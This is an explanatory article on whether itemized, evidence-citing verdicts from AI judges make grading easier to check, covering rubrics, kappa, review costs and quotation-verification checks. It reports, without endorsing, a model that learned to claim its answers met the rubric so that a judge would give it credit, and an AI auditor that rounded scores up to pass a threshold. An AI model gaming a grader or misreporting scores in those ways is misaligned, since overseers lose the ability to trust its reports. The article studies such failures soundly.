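# Auditability of criterion-level verdicts from AI judges

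## Two ways an AI judge can report a grade

An AI judge is a large language model that grades work written by a person, such as a school essay, or by another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question. The judge receives the work and grading instructions, then returns a grade, usually with a short explanation. Researchers also call this technique LLM-as-a-judge or autograding.

An AI judge can give one overall grade, called a holistic score, or an itemized report, which gives a verdict on each of a list of criteria and cites the passage on which each verdict rests. An itemized report seems to offer a reader much more to check than a single number does. Whether it makes AI grading easier to check, correct and contest depends on several conditions, any of which can fail. The cited passages have to exist and justify the verdicts, and they should reflect what actually led the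 judge to those verdicts. Someone then has to notice the mistakes, and the people who receive the grades need a way to appeal.

### Why models do the grading

Developers test AI systems by giving them tasks and grading the results. When a task has one right answer, a short program can do the grading. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such programs as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle because they fail valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. For example, a sound explanation of a drug interaction can be worded in many ways, and a program that searches for set phrases will miss many of them.

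Human experts can handle that variety, but they are slow and expensive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call the cost of human grading one of the main bottlenecks in evaluating models in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a comparison of grading methods from the research organisation RAND. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded three AI systems that search the literature and write research reports. The test had 65 questions and 931 criteria, so grading all three systems once takes 2,793 separate decisions. At one minute per decision, a person would need about 47 hours. In several of the cases that Dev and colleagues tested, an AI judge matched or beat nonexpert human graders with less than a thousandth of the time and money.

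Teachers have a more familiar reason to use AI, which is their marking load. Singapore's education ministry has built a tool called Markly that comments on students' essays. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes an English class already on its sixth draft of one assignment. Their teacher, Ghazali Abdul Wahab, estimated that marking six rounds by hand would take practically a whole term, compared with three weeks using Markly. Teachers can edit or reject the tool's suggestions before students see them. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off and grades the finished work himself because he wants students to focus on the comments.

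Universities are looking for similar relief, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), but the research it covers is a reason for caution. Gallup surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers in spring 2025 and found that grading was still one of their less common uses of AI. *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reports that about 16% used AI tools to grade at least once a month, compared with 37% who used them to prepare lessons. In a later Gallup survey, six in ten teachers used AI for work, and most said they had little or no guidance on using it responsibly for tasks such as grading.

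### Rubrics, holistic scores and itemized reports

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, for grading a piece of work. The idea comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI researchers have adopted rubrics, lists four requirements. A rubric should state its criteria in plain language, organize them, divide them into independent units, and word each one so that different graders can apply it and reach the same result. The finest-grained rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, so the grader decides whether something is present, not how good it is.

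The wording of the criteria matters a great deal. For an AI agent that handles a customer's refund, Anthropic suggests criteria such as whether the agent showed empathy and whether it based its reply on the company policy it had looked up. A grader can settle the policy question by comparing the reply with the policy, but judging empathy is far more subjective. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

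An AI judge may be given detailed criteria and still return only one number. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-4o compares each AI answer with a physician's and awards 1, 0.5 or 0. A full mark requires the answer to meet five criteria, including giving the same next steps, safety warnings and degree of urgency as the physician. A half mark means the answer is relevant and free of factual error but has exactly one of four faults: it lacks a safety warning, lacks a key recommendation, reassures the patient too much, or is too generic to act on. A reader who sees only 0.5 cannot tell which fault the answer has, even though a missing safety warning and a vague answer have very different consequences for a patient.

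*LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, has its judge decide separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and computes the score afterwards. Each of these decisions is a criterion-level verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software works the same way. It sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one point influences the judgment of others. The judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and adds a sentence or two citing evidence, which may be a passage from the work, a line number or the output of a program.

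Itemizing a grade does not guarantee that it will be more accurate. Dev and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4.1 generation and got better results from one overall score than from criteria split into weighted parts. The main reason to itemize must therefore be what people can do with the verdicts.

### From verdicts to a score

Most itemized reports still end in a single number, and the usual way to get there is a weighted sum:

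score = (points of the criteria marked met) ÷ (total points available)

If criterion *i* carries *pᵢ* points, and *vᵢ* is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", the score is Σ*pᵢvᵢ* ÷ Σ*pᵢ*. Some rubrics also attach negative points to things an answer should not contain. The formula in *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) includes those penalties in the numerator but not in the denominator. An answer that earns 6 of 10 positive points and triggers a 2-point penalty scores (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. *LiveMedBench* sets any result below zero to zero.

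Human markers sometimes grade in nearly the same way, giving total scores close to a weighted sum of criterion-level verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch had the verdicts and the teaching assistants' total scores for 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, but not the points per criterion. They estimated the points by fitting a weighted sum of the verdicts to the totals. On three of the four questions, the fit accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in scores, and the estimated points were close to whole numbers.

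The formula assumes that criteria add up independently. Dhole and colleagues object that real judgments often contain conditions, as when a patient mentions a penicillin allergy. Advice to take amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, should then change how the rest of the answer counts, but a flat sum only subtracts points. One alternative is to require every check to pass, with no partial credit. The weighted sum remains the common choice, and a reader can redo its arithmetic in seconds, though redoing the verdicts that go into it is harder.

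### An invented example

The following case is invented, though its medicine is real. A patient who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks an AI system whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. The system replies:

> Lisinopril lowers your blood pressure by relaxing your blood vessels. Ibuprofen can make it less effective, so your readings may rise while you take both. Keeping a note of what you take and when can help you combine medicines carefully. For everyday aches, paracetamol is usually a better choice than ibuprofen.

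The rubric's five criteria, worth 10 points in all, follow ordinary medical guidance. The lisinopril label, which the drug database DrugCentral reproduces, warns that ibuprofen's family of painkillers may weaken lisinopril's effect. It also warns that the combination can harm the kidneys, especially in patients who are elderly or dehydrated, or who already have reduced kidney function. The NHS's *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises patients to tell their doctor if they take ibuprofen, and Patient.info's *Can I take Lisinopril and Ibuprofen together?* recommends paracetamol as generally safer.

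A holistic judge grades the reply and returns one line: "8 out of 10, sound advice." An itemized judge grades the same reply and returns this:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Cited evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Says ibuprofen can weaken the blood-pressure effect | 3 | Met | "Ibuprofen can make it less effective, so your readings may rise while you take both." |
| 2. Warns of kidney harm | 3 | Met | "Taking the two together can also damage your kidneys." |
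| 3. Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Met | "It is sensible to be careful when combining medicines." |
| 4. Names an alternative painkiller | 1 | Not met | The answer names no other painkiller. |
| 5. Mentions existing kidney disease | 1 | Not met | The answer does not mention existing kidney disease. |
| **Score** | **10** | **8** | |

Verdict 1 is right because the sentence it cites is in the answer and fits the criterion. Verdict 2 is wrong because the judge made up the sentence it cites, and the answer has no kidney warning. Verdict 3 cites a real sentence, but that sentence only advises being careful, and the answer never advises asking a doctor or pharmacist. Verdict 4 wrongly marks its criterion as unmet, since the last paragraph names paracetamol. Verdict 5 is right.

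Verdicts 2 and 3 are false passes, where the judge marked a criterion met that the answer does not meet, and verdict 4 is a false fail, where it marked a criterion not met that the answer does meet. The false passes add 5 points and the false fail removes 1, so the score is 4 points too high. The correct score is 4 out of 10, for criteria 1 and 4.

Both judges therefore gave the same wrong grade to an answer that omits the kidney risk and never advises the patient to see a professional. The holistic line makes no specific claim about the answer that a reader could check, while the itemized report makes five, three of which are false.

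### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually find out how often an AI judge errs by comparing its verdicts with those of a person or a second judge. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of verdicts that match. In the ibuprofen case, the judge matches the correct verdict on two of the five criteria, or 40%.

Percent agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a teacher and an AI judge each decide the same 100 criteria. They agree that 80 are met and 5 are not. Of the other 15, only the judge marks 10 as met, and only the teacher marks 5 as met. Their agreement is 85%, but a judge that marked every criterion as met without reading the work would also agree with this teacher 85% of the time.

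Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge marked 90 of the 100 criteria "met" and the teacher marked 85. If each had assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78 of the criteria. Their actual agreement was 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that read nothing would get. If the teacher is right throughout, the low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the judge passed 10 of the 15 criteria that were not met.

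The two measures also differ in practice. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges grade research reports, the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53. Rao and Callison-Burch call that moderate, but under the rule of thumb in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods in medicine, anything from 0.40 to 0.59 is weak. The kappa value is therefore more useful than the label. Some critics find that kappa can understate agreement. *Assessing human–nature connection*, a study in which two assessors tried out a checklist for wetland sites, gives both measures for that reason.

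Neither measure shows that a verdict is correct unless the verdicts it is compared with are correct, and Dev and colleagues caution that human graders also make mistakes. In the ibuprofen case, two AI judges would agree perfectly on the kidney criterion if both marked it met, even though the patient was given no warning.

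## What makes a verdict auditable, and why itemizing should make checking cheaper

A verdict is auditable if a third party can tell from the record, with a limited amount of work, whether it is right. The third party might be a second teacher, or a researcher who was not involved in running the judge. The record contains the graded work, the rubric, the verdict and any evidence the judge cited.

Auditing a verdict narrows an idea that people usually apply to whole AI systems. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards, which depends on things like documentation and access to logs. *AuditMAI* (2024), a proposal for continuous auditing of AI, defines it as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. In *SoK*, a review of ways to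 mark written legal answers, Nagl (2026) says people must be able to check the standard, how it was applied to each script, and the final decision. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders should be able to verify a score without relying on the judge's own reasoning.

The definition of auditability should include the effort of checking, because anyone can check any grade by regrading the work. A record makes a verdict auditable only if it spares the reviewer most of that effort. How much effort is acceptable depends on the stakes, so a licensing exam justifies more than a homework quiz.

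*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability more narrowly, as the share of cited evidence that passes a rule for verifying it against the graded text. This measure is easy to compute, but a genuine quotation can pass the check without justifying the verdict.

### Four things that auditability is not

An accurate grade may be impossible to audit. Suppose a judge had given the ibuprofen answer its correct score, 4 out of 10, and returned nothing else. A reviewer could not tell whether the score was right without grading the answer again. The itemized report's pass on kidney harm is wrong but easy to audit, because a reviewer only has to search four sentences for the warning.

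An explanation doesn't by itself make a verdict auditable either. A judge could write "8 out of 10: the answer is clear and balanced, and shows a sound grasp of the risks," which is no easier to check than a bare score. Hong and colleagues call this fault "unverifiable score attribution" and find it in free-form reasons as well as bare scores. Rao and Callison-Burch regard even their own judges' reasons as after-the-fact rationalizations that don't replace human review. But a reader can check a verdict of "met" without any explanation if it is printed beside the sentence that recommends paracetamol.

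A verdict is reproducible if the judge returns it again when someone repeats the grading. Nagl points out that a poor rubric can cause the same error on every script, so the grades are all consistent but wrong. A verdict can be auditable even if the judge's verdicts vary between runs, because the reviewer examines the stored verdict and doesn't need to rerun the judge.

Finally, a person may have the right to appeal a verdict but little information with which to check it. Under the German examination law that Nagl describes, examiners must reconsider a grade when a candidate raises substantiated objections, but the candidate has no right to notes justifying every point. Conversely, a company testing an AI model could publish every verdict on the model's answers, so that outsiders can find the mistakes, but offer no procedure for correcting the score.

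### The argument for itemizing

The case for itemized reports rests on seven premises:

1. Each verdict answers a bounded question, such as whether the answer warns of kidney harm.
2. The evidence that the verdict cites is real.
3. That evidence supports the verdict.
4. When the judge makes a mistake, it shows up as a wrong verdict on a particular criterion.
5. Reviewers notice wrong verdicts.
6. What reviewers find in a few verdicts tells them something about the verdicts they did not check.
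7. Someone can act on the findings, by correcting the grade, repairing the judge or upholding an appeal.

If all seven hold, people can check, correct and contest an itemized grade with less effort than a holistic one. Later sections cover the evidence for each.

Some uses of a report don't depend on every premise. A student who disputes one verdict doesn't need premise 6, which matters to a university or an AI company that samples a few verdicts and trusts the rest. Checking can also still work if premises 2 and 3 occasionally fail, because a reviewer who looks up an invented quotation will find that it is missing. Premise 4 fails more easily than it seems to. If the ibuprofen rubric had no criterion about kidneys, every verdict in the report could be right and the grade would still be misleading.

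Nagl concludes that using a rubric is the most auditable way to grade legal exams, because it puts the standard in writing and lets a candidate contest each application of it. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that separate verdicts let researchers measure agreement on each criterion and find which criteria are unreliable.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an AI auditor on research packages with planted faults. For one kind of fault, the auditor flagged the problem as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the corresponding score as far as the rubric prescribed. In 17 of 23 packages, it also rounded its overall mean up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. A reader with only the scores would have missed much of what the auditor had correctly found. The paper recommends that models produce findings and that ordinary code compute the grade from them.

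*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compared 29 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. The explanations allowed this kind of checking in five experiments, and only in those five did they clearly help people and AI together do better than either alone. Most of the other explanations showed which words or features had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, so the pattern is suggestive but doesn't test their theory.

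Quoting the answer makes some grading criteria easier to check than others. A reviewer can tell whether an answer names another painkiller by reading the quoted sentence. For a criterion such as empathy, the quote only shows which words the judge considered empathetic, and two careful reviewers may still disagree about whether they are.

Nagl also acknowledges doubts. The most awkward evidence comes from JudgmentBench, a study in which practising attorneys graded AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, each answered at three levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the order of quality almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but their rubric scores barely recovered it. Nagl objects that the study created its quality levels by prompting, so every aspect of an answer got better or worse together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. Still, the result fits a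 worry that qualities such as persuasiveness are hard to capture with criteria fixed in advance. If so, a report could be easy to check line by line and still miss much of what makes the work good. Nagl adds that nobody has yet tested whether examiners catch a judge's confident mistakes in legal exams, so premise 5 remains open in that setting.

### A worked example of the cost

How much time itemizing saves depends on how much of the report a reviewer checks. As an invented example, suppose that grading a piece of work from scratch takes 10 minutes, and that the report has seven "met" verdicts and three "not met" verdicts. Checking a quotation takes half a minute if the report gives its location. Checking the "not met" verdicts requires reading the whole work once, which takes 3 minutes, and then half a minute for each verdict.

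| What the reviewer does | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Grades the work again | | 10 |
| Checks all ten verdicts | 7 × 0.5 + 3 + 3 × 0.5 | 8 |
| Checks the seven "met" verdicts | 7 × 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Checks one "not met" verdict | 3 + 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Checks one "met" verdict | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking every verdict takes only a fifth less time than regrading. Checking one disputed "met" verdict takes a twentieth of the time of regrading, which is the only way to examine a disputed holistic score. Large savings therefore come from checking only a few verdicts.

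The half-minute estimate also assumes that the quotation is real and relevant. If it isn't, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the work meets the criterion, because some other passage might show that it does. The reviewer then has to read the work and decide, which takes another 3.5 minutes. If a fraction *p* of quotations fail, settling one "met" verdict takes an average of 0.5 + 3.5*p* minutes. That is 0.85 minutes if one quotation in ten fails, and 2.25 minutes if one in two fails. Unreliable citations therefore use up much of the time saved, even when reviewers catch every bad one.

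### Why "not met" verdicts cost more

In the table, one "not met" verdict takes as much work to check as seven "met" verdicts. A reviewer can confirm a "met" verdict by reading one passage that contains what the criterion requires. A "not met" verdict means that the required content appears nowhere in the work, so the reviewer has to look through the work to confirm it. As Nagl notes, an omission has no passage to quote, so the judge has to give a reason instead.

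Fok and Weld illustrate the same difference with a maze. An AI claims that there is a route from the entrance to the exit and draws it. Following the line takes far less effort than solving the maze. But if the line runs through a wall, the maze may still have a solution.

Checking one quotation takes about as long in a 50-page report as in a four-sentence answer. Confirming that a work never mentions something takes longer as the work gets longer, and may take an hour or more for the report.

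A mistaken "not met" verdict is still easy to overturn if someone knows where to look. In the ibuprofen case, pointing to the word "paracetamol" is enough to refute the false fail. A student who disputes a "not met" verdict on an essay can often do the same, because they know what they wrote.

The labels "met" and "not met" are also only a rough guide to how much work a verdict takes to check. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes an AI auditor that compares a judge's explanations with its verdicts. Under the auditor's instructions, a positive verdict needs support for every required part of a criterion, while a negative one needs only one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. So if a criterion requires the correct date of a treaty and the essay gives the wrong one, the judge can quote the error and the reviewer can confirm the "not met" verdict in seconds.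 For a criterion such as "does not recommend aspirin", "met" is harder to check than "not met", because the reviewer must confirm that the recommendation is absent.

The effort of checking a verdict is also separate from the chance that a reviewer spots an error in it. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, interviewed teaching assistants who had marked economics essays with an AI tool called FeedbackWriter. The assistants found the AI stricter than they were, and several preferred this. A wrong "missing" verdict made them look again, whereas one of them feared overlooking a problem that the AI had wrongly approved. They were reading the essays anyway, so a "missing" verdict did not require an extra reading.

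FeedbackWriter also highlights the sentences in which a student seems to attempt each criterion, which gives the marker somewhere to start when checking a "missing" verdict. But a marker who reads only those sentences is trusting the AI to have found every attempt.

### Measured review times

Few studies have directly measured how long people take to check an AI judge's verdicts. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), a study of olympiad exams, had no logs of human grading time suitable for a comparison. It does report that roughly 20 graders spend two and a half days on about 350 scripts, or about seven scripts per grader per day. Regrading scripts like those would take far longer than the hypothetical 10 minutes.

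The best figures for checking a located passage come from news summaries. In *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026), annotators judged whether cited text supported each claim in a summary. They took 31 seconds per claim when the citation was a whole passage, 14 seconds when it was a short span, and 9 seconds with the even shorter spans from Guan's system. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) likewise found that precise citations roughly halved checking time. The invented figure of half a minute therefore seems about right for whole-passage citations and too high for short spans.

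Better citations do little to speed up the checking of "not met" verdicts. If each quotation in the worked example takes 14 seconds to check, checking all ten verdicts takes about 6.1 minutes instead of 8, and the three "not met" verdicts account for nearly three quarters of that time.

Explanations can speed up checking too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people took about 1 minute to check each factual claim with an explanation from ChatGPT, compared with 2.5 minutes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Faster checking is useful only if people still catch errors, and the paper's full title ends with the caveat "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong".

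In a study by Lu and colleagues, one expert took a little over 13 hours to grade 60 student economics essays from scratch on 35 criteria each. That is about 13 minutes per essay but 22 seconds per criterion, because one reading of the essay serves all 35. Checking 35 quotations at half a minute each would take 17.5 minutes, longer than grading the essay afresh. At Guan's 9 to 14 seconds each, it would take between 5 and 8 minutes. On a long rubric, then, whether a full check saves time can depend on how precise the citations are.

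Lu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial of FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The assistants saw the AI's verdict on every criterion, kept 88.7% of the verdicts and corrected the rest. They spent about as long grading as they did without the AI, partly because they wrote more feedback, 286 words per essay compared with 157. They also said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's verdict, a sensible precaution that meant they did the grading as well as the checking. The trial cannot separate these effects. Like the worked example, it suggests that a person who reviews everything should not expect to save much time.

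### Where the savings come from in practice

Grading tools that promise large savings usually have people review only part of the output. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that instructors accept the answers to which the AI gives full credit and spend their time on partly correct or ambiguous ones. Instructors then check the answers that lost points, where "not met" verdicts are most likely, but miss any criteria the AI wrongly marked as met on full-credit answers.

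Selective review also helps with AI behaviour. In Petri, an open-source testing tool, one model holds long conversations with another, and a judge scores the transcripts on many dimensions, giving a justification and quotations. Anthropic says the judge surfaces the most concerning transcripts for human review. A researcher can quickly look up a quoted threat or lie, but would have to read a whole transcript with a clean score to confirm that it contains neither.

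*Pensieve Grader* (2025), which describes a tool for marking handwritten science and mathematics, estimates that the tool saves 40% to 80% of grading time. If *I* students answer *J* problems and each answer takes *t* minutes to grade, marking by hand takes *tIJ* minutes. With the tool, it takes *t*(*IJ* − *c*) minutes, where *c* is the number of answers that the AI graded correctly and with high confidence. Every other answer still takes the full *t* minutes, so the estimate includes only the time saved on answers that nobody reviews, and none from faster checking. The share of answers that can skip review may be small. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which about 70% of items had to go to people before the results matched human accuracy. By the same formula, the saving there would have been about 30%.

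## Checking that the quoted evidence exists

Before a reviewer opens an itemized report, a program can check whether each quotation in it appears in the graded work. This is the easiest part of the report to verify, and the program doesn't need to understand the rubric or the work to do it.

### How the check works

A typical check has five steps:

1. A program splits the work into numbered units, such as sentences, lines or paragraphs.
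2. The judge cites a unit for each verdict and copies the relevant words from it.
3. The program may normalize the quotation and the work, for example by ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.
4. It looks for the quotation in the cited unit and accepts either an exact match or one above a similarity threshold.
5. If it finds no match, it removes the credit, runs the judge again or passes the verdict to a person.

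The unit number shows a reviewer where to look. It also makes the check stricter, because a short phrase is less likely to occur by chance in one particular sentence than somewhere in a long essay.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, check quotations very strictly when grading AI answers to health and science questions. The judge must copy an unbroken string from a numbered line, with the same capitals, punctuation and spacing. If a criterion concerns the answer as a whole, the judge may leave the quotation out, so the script has nothing to check. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's ideas are, is far more lenient. It counts a piece of a quotation as found if at least 60% of its tokens (words or parts of words) align with the source, and it allows gaps of up to 300 tokens between pieces.

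### What strict and loose matching get wrong

The ibuprofen answer ends with the sentence "For everyday aches, paracetamol is usually a better choice than ibuprofen." Suppose a judge quotes that sentence with small changes, and a loose matcher accepts any quotation if at least 80% of its words appear in the sentence.

| Quotation | Exact match | Exact match after normalizing | 80% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
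| "for everyday aches paracetamol is usually a better choice than ibuprofen" | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "For everyday aches, paracetamol is generally a better choice than ibuprofen." | Fails | Fails | Passes (10 of 11) |
| "For everyday aches, paracetamol is not usually a better choice than ibuprofen." | Fails | Fails | Passes (11 of 12) |

Exact matching rejects the first quotation because of trivial differences. Normalizing the text before matching prevents this. Loose matching accepts a quotation that reverses the meaning, and scores it slightly higher than the one with a harmless synonym.

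Misspellings in student writing create another problem for strict matching. In an essay that Hong and colleagues use as an example, the student wrote "defineatly" and "oppurtunity". If a judge corrects the spelling when it quotes such a passage, the quotation will fail an exact match even though the judge found the right passage. Weak spellers' essays could therefore produce more failed quotations than other essays of similar quality.

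### The check applied to the ibuprofen report

An exact-match check accepts the quotation in verdict 1. It rejects the invented quotation in verdict 2 and the one in verdict 3, which rewords the sentence about keeping a note of medicines.

Counting shared words cannot distinguish the invented quotation from the reworded one. Each has nine words and shares only two with the closest sentence. The invented quotation shares "can" and "your", and the reworded one shares "when" and "medicines". A threshold low enough to accept the reworded quotation would also accept the invented one.

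Running the judge again can tell them apart. The check catches only verdict 2, because there is no kidney warning for the judge to copy. Verdict 3 is also wrong, but it can pass because the judge can copy the note-keeping sentence exactly. Verdicts 4 and 5 quote nothing, so the check never tests them. Removing the 3 points for verdict 2 lowers the score from 8 to 5, which is still one point too high.

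Automatically removing credit when a quotation fails the check can create new errors, because the verdict may still be correct. If verdict 1 had quoted "Ibuprofen may weaken lisinopril", automatic removal would have turned a correct verdict into a false fail and taken 3 points from the answer.

### What to do with a failed quotation

Nagl argues that when a quotation fails verification in a law exam, the error is the grading system's, not the candidate's. The system should then run again, abstain or leave the decision to the examiner, but never deduct marks. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of how AI systems use search results, applies a similar rule to AI work. Its AI marker can assign only passing outcomes, and code checks each quotation used to support them. Unverified quotations and adverse findings go to a person.

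Wang and colleagues remove credit when a quotation fails the check, and *OpenNovelty* automatically withdraws a judgment that an earlier paper undermines a novelty claim if the quotation behind it fails. Wang and colleagues have good reason to be strict because they use rubric scores to train models, and false passes can reinforce bad behavior. Removing credit is much harder to justify when grading students, who could lose marks because the judge copied a quotation incorrectly.

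Running the judge again also has a weakness, because it selects for quotations that match. A judge biased toward passing the kidney criterion might copy an irrelevant sentence the second time.

If the system only labels a failed quotation, the report's reader has to take the label seriously, and an early experiment showed that AI judges may not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a third model, which couldn't see the story, chose between them. A program looked up the debaters' quotations in the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labelled each one verified or unverified.

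To test whether the judge used the labels, Khan and colleagues relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified. With their first prompts, this made little difference to the judge's accuracy across 150 questions, so it accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They then explained the labels more clearly and added advice on using them. With the new prompts, accuracy was high when the debater defending the wrong answer had the unverified quotations, and low when the debater defending the right answer had them.

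The low accuracy in the second case also shows the harm a faulty matcher can do, because those quotations were genuine and only their labels had changed. However, Khan and colleagues found that judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even after being told not to. Their experiments used GPT-4-generation models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Even so, having code act on a failed match is safer than relying on the next reader to notice a label.

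### RULERS

Hong and colleagues build the existence check into a complete grading method called RULERS. It works with an off-the-shelf judge and has three stages.

In the first stage, a model turns a human-written rubric into a fixed package. For ASAP 2.0, a collection of students' argumentative essays, the package contains four traits (claim, evidence, organization and language), a 20-item checklist, descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. RULERS locks the package with a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does. The judge then applies the same checklist to every essay instead of reinterpreting the rubric each time.

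The evidence rules depend on the type of criterion:

| Type of criterion | Example | Evidence the judge gives | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | States a clear position | A quotation from one sentence | The words are in that sentence |
| Span | Orders reasons coherently | A passage from a paragraph | The passage is in that paragraph |
| Global | Keeps an overall focus | A short diagnosis with supporting passages | The supporting passages are where the judge says |
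| Weakly groundable | Is readable enough for the task | A remark, with lower confidence or a flag for human review | No quotation to match |

The model that writes the package also assigns these types, and it isn't always consistent. When Hong and colleagues converted a rubric for summaries three times, the number of items needing a sentence quotation averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. So the share of a rubric that quotation matching can cover depends partly on which version gets locked.

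In the second stage, the judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. RULERS adds up the marks for each trait, divides the total by the maximum possible and converts the result to the grading scale. For example, marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 add up to 6 out of 10, or 0.6, which converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The judge must copy its quotations verbatim and give their sentence numbers. Its instructions tell it to report lower confidence if the evidence is weak, instead of inventing support. A verification function then tests each piece of evidence:

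V(*e*, *U*) = 1 if evidence *e* satisfies the rule for its type when compared with the numbered units *U*, and 0 otherwise

In the third stage, RULERS uses 200 examples scored by people to adjust its results to human grading habits. It fits a formula that predicts the human score from the trait scores and other signals, such as the judge's confidence. It then adjusts the predictions so that each grade is about as common as it is among human graders.

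RULERS and the human grader both gave the example essay, by a sixth-grade student, a 4. The essay's verification record lists eight pieces of evidence for 20 decisions, and all eight count as valid, including a general remark about readability that contains no quotation. Many decisions can therefore lack matched text even when all the listed evidence passes the check.

### What the ablation measured

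To see what each part of RULERS contributes, Hong and colleagues ran an ablation, which means removing one part at a time. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for grading scales that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ*wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ* ÷ Σ*wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*), where *wᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)² ÷ (highest grade − lowest grade)²

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is how often one grader gives *i* while the other gives *j*, and *Eᵢⱼ* is how often chance alone would produce that pair. On a scale from 1 to 6, a disagreement of one grade has a weight of 0.04 and a disagreement of three grades 0.36.

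| Material | Full RULERS | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, student essays | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.683 ± 0.041 |
| DREsS, essays by English learners | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.509 ± 0.022 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 |
| WebNLG, text generated from data | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |

Removing evidence lowered agreement on all four datasets, two of student work and two used to test AI-generated text. The standard errors, shown after the ± signs, are large compared with these drops. The largest drop, on WebNLG, is about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. On every dataset, removing evidence lowered agreement less than removing either the locked rubric or the final adjustment to human score patterns.

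The version without evidence dropped both the requirement to quote and the check on quotations, so the ablation cannot show which of them helped. It also measured how closely the scores matched human scores, not whether people could audit the verdicts more easily.

### How often judges misquote

Published figures on how often AI judges misquote are hard to find. Hong and colleagues include the share of valid evidence in their definition of auditability, but they report it only for the example essay. Wang and colleagues come closest to a larger measurement. One of their models had learned to claim that its answers satisfied the rubric, and the judge often accepted these claims. The researchers regraded 3,082 of 4,096 answers, telling the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote support for each content criterion it marked as met.

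Regrading cut the mean score across all 4,096 answers from 0.830 to 0.422. A script then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer. This lowered the mean to 0.404, which removed about 4% of the remaining credit. The share was higher among the regraded answers, because the other quarter couldn't lose any credit. Some of the rejected quotations were real headings or requests, so the loss doesn't measure how often quotations were invented.

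The script's small effect is less surprising given what the model had learned to write. One answer that earned full marks stated that it met the rubric criteria. A judge could quote that sentence word for word, and an existence check would accept it.

Legal citations in AI answers show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to laws that didn't exist, while 45.2% pointed to real laws that didn't support the claim, so an existence check would have caught about one faulty citation in 30. The rates may be quite different for AI judges, because they have the graded work in front of them and don't have to cite it from memory. Invented sources may still be the rarer fault in itemized reports.

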